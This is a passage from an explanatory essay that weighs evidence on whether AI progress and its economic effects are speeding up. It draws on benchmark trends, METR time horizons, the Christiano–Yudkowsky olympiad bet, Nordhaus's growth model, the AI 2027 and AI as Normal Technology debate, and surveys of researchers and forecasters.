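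On three of the four measures Epoch tried, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we cannot tell from the data exactly how growth is speeding up. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

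That exception matters because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both fields, so developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. Progress may not have sped up nearly as much in work that is harder to check.

Epoch AI is also cautious about the word "reasoning". Within a few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models use far more computing power on each answer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. A method that looks for one breakpoint will always produce a date, even if the change was spread over a year.

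People who expect AI to improve itself predict that progress will keep accelerating. So far, the rate of progress has increased only once, then held steady for two years. New training methods devised by people explain the increase well enough.

As in computing, the trend is now too steep for a ten-year jump to be likely. At 14 points a year, such a jump would require a gain of 140 points from one model, more than three times the total gain from GPT-4 to Astra. A single release could transform a profession without counting as a ten-year jump.

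### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress in units that are easier to understand. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long each takes a skilled person. They then test a model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success is its 50% time horizon. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, a model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes.

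METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour and GPT-5 just over three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is 7.7 doublings in 35 months. METR had originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate the same progress would have taken 54 months:

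7.7 × 7 − 35 ≈ 19 months

By this measure AI was about a year and a half ahead of its old trend, compared with nine years on the Epoch index. The old trends differ because METR's goes back to 2019 and was already steep, while the one in the worked example began with the slow year after GPT-4.

The estimate of how fast the horizon is now growing depends on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, are closer to four months. Epoch's index and METR's horizon agree reasonably well on the current pace. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The agreement is encouraging but is not independent confirmation, because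 both measures rate many of the same models and lean towards programming.

A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offered a less dramatic interpretation. METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The reader thought this horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, then grown quickly while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and since returned to its earlier slope at a higher level. The episode would then be a jump spread over several models, not a lasting change of slope. The UK institute's estimate of a 4.2-month doubling time for the same 80% horizon counts against this, but both interpretations are based on few models.

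The latest figures are the least reliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete most of its long tasks. If a model succeeds at 70% of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by days. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warns that its current tasks cannot support estimates above that.

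Correcting a statistical flaw in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The shortage of long tasks is a much more serious problem, and it makes the horizon least informative just when people most want to know whether progress is speeding up again.

### Why single tests move so abruptly

Steady progress on the index can produce a sudden leap on a particular test, depending on the test's slope *α* in Epoch's formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the first gain takes eleven months and the second two and a half years. At the old rate of three points a year, the first would have taken four years and the second nearly twelve.

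On a steep test, models therefore seem to make little progress and then improve suddenly. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, asks models to work out the rules of small unfamiliar games, which people can do without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

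Steepness alone probably does not explain a rise this fast. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%, is at 155 on Epoch's index, 12 points below Astra. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose as steeply with the index as scores on the original ARC-AGI, a 12-point gain would have raised the score to about 6%. Either the new test is much steeper, or models have improved much faster at this kind of task than at others. Developers choose what to train their models for, and a prominent test on which all models score near zero is an obvious target.

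The software around the model, called a harness, also made a large difference. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same Astra model scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness and 62.7% with the foundation's standard one. The adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The difference between the 0.5% of March and the 99.9% therefore reflects changes in both the model and the harness.

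Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, still called Astra a "meaningful step change", and even the lower score is much higher than the spring's results. But the foundation cautioned that its games are closed and predictable, so a perfect score does not establish general intelligence.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was solved almost as quickly. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives Astra's score as 97.6%. Between those two results, Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in this tier with a corrected set of 43. Errors in the answer key could have lowered the early scores, but they don't explain a score of 5%, because models could still have scored 58% even if 42% of the tier had been unanswerable.

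The marking also hides gradual improvement, because a model that gets nine of a problem's ten steps right but the final answer wrong earns no credit. Over the same fourteen months, the highest score on Epoch's index rose from about 147.5 to 167, only a little faster than its usual rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued over whether such leaps occur as language models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On an arithmetic test, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), then improved sharply. The paper listed dozens of similar cases. If abilities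 appear this way, a developer might train a somewhat larger model and get a dangerous skill that no one had tested for.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp turns mostly came from the scoring. For example, if a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only when all five digits are right, a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* scores *p*⁵.

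| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, while the score in the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, its score rose smoothly instead of suddenly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

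Later work partly supported the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, and then they improved. This pattern held even when the scoring gave partial credit. A group led by Charlie Snell found that researchers can sometimes predict an ability by giving weaker models extra training on the task. This worked for models trained with as little as about a quarter of the computing power at which the ability first appears without the extra training, so the method gives some useful warning, but not much.

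The critics were right that many of the leaps depended on the choice of score, but the leaps could still be important. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an employer may have no use for an assistant that gets only four digits out of five right. For such purposes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and smooth improvement in the underlying ability produces the threshold effect that Treder's two curves allow.

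### The olympiad bet

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky came out of their 2021 debate about takeoff, when they discussed how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day, six-problem contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as human contestants. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

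Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%. He defined this as usually problem 6, but substituted problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects. He was less sure that an AI would miss gold, because a contestant can sometimes win it by solving four or five easier problems, and an AI would have four contests in which to get a favorable set.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, but it was an algebra problem and that year's problem 3 was combinatorics. Under Christiano's exception, problem 3 therefore counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it.

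A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems. OpenAI's model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the result did not come from a narrow method built for the task. Both companies' models solved five problems and failed the sixth, so Yudkowsky won on the gold medal, but Christiano's more confident forecast about the hardest problem held up.

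The terms of the bet left some room for argument. Christiano had borrowed them from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal that required developers to publish their system before the contest, and neither company had done so. Yudkowsky had objected to that condition from the start and had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could get a gold. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

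Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, which is worth one bit of evidence:

log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92% ÷ 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. By this rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. One reader thought this far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and withdrew the rule. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but at 16% he too had thought gold unlikely, unless his private estimate was much higher.

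The result is stronger evidence about when powerful AI might arrive than about whether it will arrive suddenly. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said he would change his mind less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also pointed out that the bet hardly tested his belief in continuous progress, because he expected it mainly in crowded, valuable fields, and few people were working on machine proofs in 2021. By 2025 the field was no longer neglected, and a silver medal had come a year before the gold.

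## Economic and social effects: is a break visible?

A mathematics medal shows that a machine has improved, but it changes little for people outside mathematics. Following Treder's second curve requires data on output, wages, jobs and people's habits. People have expected a break in such figures for over a century. The historian Henry Adams, whose forecast Fisher and Severini describe, extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded by 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but the world economy grew by about 3% that year.

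### How steady progress could produce runaway growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version published in a journal in 2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what the statistics should look like if a break were approaching. Computing had become 53% cheaper a year on average since 1940, but he saw no necessary link between this and economic growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials.

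His model's outcome depends on how easily firms can replace those other inputs with information. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their use of capital relative to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is below one, firms spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computers as prices fall, and growth slows to the pace of the inputs that aren't improving. If it is above one, firms buy so many more computers that capital's share of income climbs towards 100%.

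Capital then produces nearly all output, and some of that output becomes new capital. Let *Y* be output, *K* the stock of capital, *s* the share of output that people save and *h* the yearly rate at which capital improves. Ignoring wear and tear, growth approaches

growth of output = *h* + *s* × (*Y*/*K*)

Better capital produces more per unit, so *Y*/*K* itself rises at the rate *h*, and growth keeps getting faster.

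Nordhaus simulated this with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, even though nearly all income was going to capital.

The delay is long because of the elasticity. At 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, that ratio has to rise sixfold, so effective capital per worker has to rise by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. Improvement of 10% a year would take 94 years to achieve this by itself, though investment shortens the wait. At an elasticity of 2, effective capital per worker would have to rise only 36-fold, which would take 38 years at 10% a year.

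This is close to a mathematical version of Treder's proposal. The post *Failed Singularity Model* on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Consumers could also speed up growth if they spent a growing share of their money on whatever was improving fastest. Nordhaus tested this with US figures for 89 kinds of spending since 1929. The products whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

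### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus placed the break at the point where growth passes 20% a year, which is almost the same pace as the four-year doubling in Christiano's "slow" takeoff. He then looked for six signs of it in American data that mostly ended in 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching break | What the data showed | Sign present? | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | About one, though higher for information capital | Unclear | |
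| Productivity growth rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | No | |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Yes | 85 to 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | No | |
| Information's share of all capital rising | Rising, although the share of computers themselves had slipped | Yes | More than 100 years |
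| Unmeasured gains from computers appearing in other industries | No broad acceleration outside information technology | No | |

The date for capital's share comes from a simple extrapolation. Capital's share of income was about 40% in 2015, and in the simulation growth passes 20% a year once that share reaches 80%. If the share rises 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take 85 years to reach that level, in about 2100. Nordhaus called the exercise primitive and noted that some analysts attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing or faulty measurement.

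The tests are good evidence that computers were not about to transform growth in 2015, but weaker evidence about AI, because they rely on the assumption that machines will go on replacing labour at about the old rate. In one of Nordhaus's own examples, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft's crew falls from two to one, but becomes infinite when the aircraft is a drone with no pilot. Nobody could tell from a century of crew sizes how close engineers were to removing the last pilot. If AI becomes able to do whole jobs, all six tests might stay negative until shortly beforehand.

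Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of Nordhaus's tests with data for 2025 or 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labour's share of income in non-farm businesses fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Capital's share was therefore still rising, as Nordhaus's third test requires. The same release reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the quarter, which could look like a break, but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, which is ordinary growth.

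### Why new technologies take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known recent case for gradual change in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most work, but over decades. They do not predict that the technology will stall, and wrote in their newsletter of the same name that its effects would be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

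Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, divided the route from laboratory to society into four stages.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same few ideas |
| Building of products | An editor that helps write code | Making a capable model reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
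| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms and changing laws and norms |

Later stages also feed back into earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, just as self-driving cars had to learn on real roads over decades.

The standard historical example is the electric motor. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, electric motors existed in the late nineteenth century but took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory floor to suit the work instead of lining everything up along a central shaft. Steam had also been slow to produce economic gains, which Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*,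 dates to after 1830, decades after James Watt's engine.

These cases are more persuasive as evidence of reorganisation than of its speed. A factory owner had to scrap buildings and machinery that still worked, whereas a firm can give its whole staff a new AI model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such deployment is nearly instant, but argue that slow deployment was only one source of delay and that regulation and habit still hold back adoption. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks.

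Radiology is their most striking modern case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case a machine could pass every test of those tasks and still not replace the worker. He does not think radiologists kept their jobs because they can still do some task better than the machines.

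The theory's weakness is that it rules out little. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core "almost tautological" and decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they consider such scenarios meaningless. They also wrote that no single breakthrough should make anyone doubt their view. This is consistent with a claim about diffusion, but it leaves critics few dated predictions to test.

They did make two firm predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, describes both as already false or soon to be. The evidence on persuasion comes close to refuting the second prediction. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at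 raising donations. But giving to charity, though it costs money, isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so the result does not quite refute the prediction as worded.

The evidence on forecasting is thinner. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one question about 2040, to which two AI systems answered 7% and 8.8% and a human with an outstanding record answered 5 to 10%. These similar answers do not show that the AI systems forecast better than the best humans, though one system took only five minutes and cost $8.

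### The *AI 2027* scenario and its pace so far

Two weeks before that essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a sudden break. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its systems write code better than any human, and by September they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year, and the United States and China race to use it. The story then splits into two endings.

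In *AI 2027*, most of the improvement in AI happens in an isolated laboratory, before the public sees the best systems. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main contrast with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI improves through contact with its users. By the time the technology in the scenario reaches the wider economy, it is good enough to remove the obstacles to its own adoption. A superintelligent system could, for example, redesign factories itself, avoiding a delay like the fifty years that owners took to work out where to put electric motors.

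*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the team behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, disputes six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, and slow diffusion is the first on its list. But Kokotajlo's own record gives the gradual side some support. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the technical predictions in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, as "eerily accurate". Its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded to one of the two men in a podcast.

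In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities in the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything ran at that pace from April 2025, the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028 rather than March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029 rather than December 2027. This calculation assumes a constant shortfall, whereas the scenario depends on progress speeding up. It also relies on the AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions, though the result was unfavourable.

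The average combines different results for revenue and research speed, and the difference matters for Treder's two curves. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and pulling further ahead. One of the lowest marks was for how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the scenario's authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Customers were therefore paying for AI sooner than even the scenario had projected, while the feedback that was supposed to cause the break was behind schedule.

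### What the two groups agreed on

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop in Washington looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then organised a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

The two groups' most important agreement is about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans in practically everything. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until then. When it takes over one task, people will move to another, and when it automates part of AI research, some other part will hold up the work. Strong AGI would end this pattern because it would learn the new tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their account will have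 failed if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

Economists have long argued over the same point. Nordhaus quotes a 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, that computers would do anything a man can do. Simon still expected a "not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus thought the first prediction made the second unlikely, as the joint statement also implies.

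Both groups expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025. They thought AI might by then beat expert humans on most existing tests, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath show that AI is quickly approaching that level on tests. Both groups also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029, which already looks doubtful. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though it warned that the unchecked results could contain errors.

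They still disagreed about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need a long period of real-world feedback, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario. They expect very fast progress once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent this, but they have said they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does learn to improve itself.

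### Adoption, output and jobs

Individuals have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. In an August 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 40% of American adults used it, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer took three years to reach that level. The comparison favours AI, as Kurzweil's favoured the Web, because users already owned the devices they needed and could start for free.

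Narayanan and Kapoor complain that such figures count people who have tried AI without measuring how much they use it. They especially dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, and stops before the early curiosity could fade. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. But it kept growing after that, with OpenAI reporting 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and more than 800 million that October.

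Their point about intensity is stronger. Narayanan cites estimates that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours. If AI makes that work 25% more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. Even the upper figure is a one-time gain, equal to about five months of ordinary growth at 2% a year, and would be hard to see in national statistics.

They also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that figure for free users and 7% for Plus subscribers. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025, the share of free users using reasoning models rose to 7% within days. Use of a feature can therefore stay low for a year and then rise within days once people no longer have to select it.

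Firms are adopting AI more slowly than individuals. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would use it by about 2031. This is fast for a business technology, but it does not look like a break. The survey also counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI.

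A sudden effect should appear first in programming, where the tools are best and a programmer can adopt them without rebuilding an office. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. This matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that speeding up one step moves the delay to testing, deciding what to build, or finding customers.

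The clearest sign of disruption is in the employment of young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford use payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2025 they reported that employment in this group had fallen 13% relative to less exposed workers. Their update a year later put the group's employment 19% below that of peers, though the update's title began "No Widespread Displacement". The growing gap is unlikely to be noise, but it could still partly reflect the end of the pandemic hiring boom at technology firms, because programmers are among the most exposed workers.

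National economic figures show no clear break so far. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, reported in May 2026 that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted their economic argument. Thompson noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Many economists are still worried. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, describes "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organised in July 2026 and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. Their concern is a reason to watch the figures closely, but it is an opinion about the future, not evidence that a break has begun.

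By late 2026, individual use and company revenue had grown faster than they did with earlier technologies, but there was no visible effect on national productivity. It is too early to conclude that AI is taking longer than the personal computer did to raise productivity. IBM launched its PC in 1981, well over a decade before the productivity gains that More mentioned to Kurzweil, and ChatGPT is not quite four years old.

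### How to tell the two futures apart

Both groups expected 2029 to begin normally, so ordinary economic statistics until then will not favour either. The blogger oliviahelens makes a similar point about the evidence so far in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepting that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The two accounts differ mainly in what should happen after AI takes over AI research.

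| What to watch | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress after AI automates AI research | Limited by the need for real-world data and feedback | Accelerates dramatically |
| Workers whose tasks AI takes over | They move to other tasks, including the control of AI | The same at first, until AI learns the new tasks as well |
| Spread through the economy | Still slow, because laws and organisations change slowly | Fast, because the AI can remove many of the obstacles |
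| Output growth | Gradual improvement, as with electricity or the internet | A sharp break soon after strong AGI |

Evidence on the first row of the table should appear years before evidence on the last, and mostly inside a few companies. If AI does nearly all of a laboratory's research for a year and the laboratory's models improve no faster than before, the mechanism in *AI 2027* will have failed, whatever else AI achieves. Evidence against the gradual account could take longer to appear. Models might improve very rapidly while adoption by firms kept rising by six percentage points a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor could then fairly claim to have been right about diffusion. Their account would be in serious doubt if the firms that gave AI the most freedom began to grow so fast that competitors had to copy them within months.

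## Attempts to settle the disagreement between forecasters

Governments and investors have to make decisions long before that evidence arrives. Anyone who cannot judge the technical arguments must decide how much to trust the majority over the minority. Siding with the majority is reasonable if people formed their opinions independently and are about equally well informed. It is less reasonable if most of the majority borrowed the same assumption, or if the minority spent years on a question that the majority considered only briefly.

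The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to do without counting heads. He split Vinge's singularity into three events: people build machines of human-level intelligence within a hundred years (*A*), those machines rapidly make themselves far more intelligent (*B*), and the world changes beyond recognition (*C*). Each event requires the one before, so

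*p*(*C*) = *p*(*A*) × *p*(*B* given *A*) × *p*(*C* given *B*)

Nielsen argued that nobody understands the brain well enough to justify a figure below 10% or above 90% for either of the first two terms. He allowed 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying the extremes gives a range from 0.2% to 73%, and he thought a moderate person would end up between 1% and 50%.

One reader objected that adding steps to the chain would lower the final probability. Nielsen replied that the formula is an identity, so splitting a step doesn't change the result. That is true if people adjust their estimates to match, but they may not. Someone who split the chain into six steps and gave each one 20% to 80% would get a range of 0.006% to 26%. The method is a good argument against dismissing a singularity out of hand, but it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 1% and 50%.

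### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately asks the same about every occupation. It carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 answers after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

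| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

A machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the forecast dates for these two milestones should be close together. In the latest survey they are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large. The choice of question therefore affects the answer much more than eight years of AI progress did. But four differently worded questions about human extinction or something similar got similar answers, as Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, points out in its *FAQ*.

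Researchers' forecast of when AI will be able to do every task has moved earlier with each revision. This might mean that they keep underestimating progress, since people who use evidence well should be surprised in both directions about equally often. But there have been only three revisions, and 13 of the 19 years of total change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

Each participant also received one of three questions about suddenness. One described the intelligence explosion argument, that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 29% of the 299 who answered thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. In 2016, the shares were 29%, 21% and 50%.

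Another group had to assume that machines could already do every task and estimate the chance that technology would then improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, the same as in 2016. The third group estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions, with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

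These answers do not fully support either of Treder's camps, because most respondents doubted that the change would be abrupt but still expected it to be enormous. If a tenfold speed-up took thirty years, the rate of progress would grow by 8% a year, whereas over two years it would have to more than triple each year. Respondents also thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than vastly superhuman machines, although different people answered the two questions. Perhaps many expected large numbers of cheap machines to be enough for such a speed-up, as in Hanson's world of emulations.

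Survey respondents may not be typical. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average to take part in 2023, but seniority made little difference to opinions about very bad outcomes. Portfolio also notes that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

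That gap could affect the answers about suddenness. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading laboratories in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff see systems before anyone else does, but their careers and shares also depend on rapid progress. An outsider can't easily tell which explains the difference.

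A biased sample can also anticipate what the wider field will later predict. The people Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, on a somewhat easier definition. According to Fisher and Severini, about 68% of them came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and singularity enthusiasts were, they suspect, overrepresented. The wider field gave similar dates about a decade later. This is a reason not to dismiss a minority just because its members chose to study the subject, though it doesn't show that the dates are right.

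### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters, a caution that also appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought together 89 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity. The participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

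After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the participants had also predicted events in the following few years. In 2025 FRI published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the forecasts on 38 questions. Four were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

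| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

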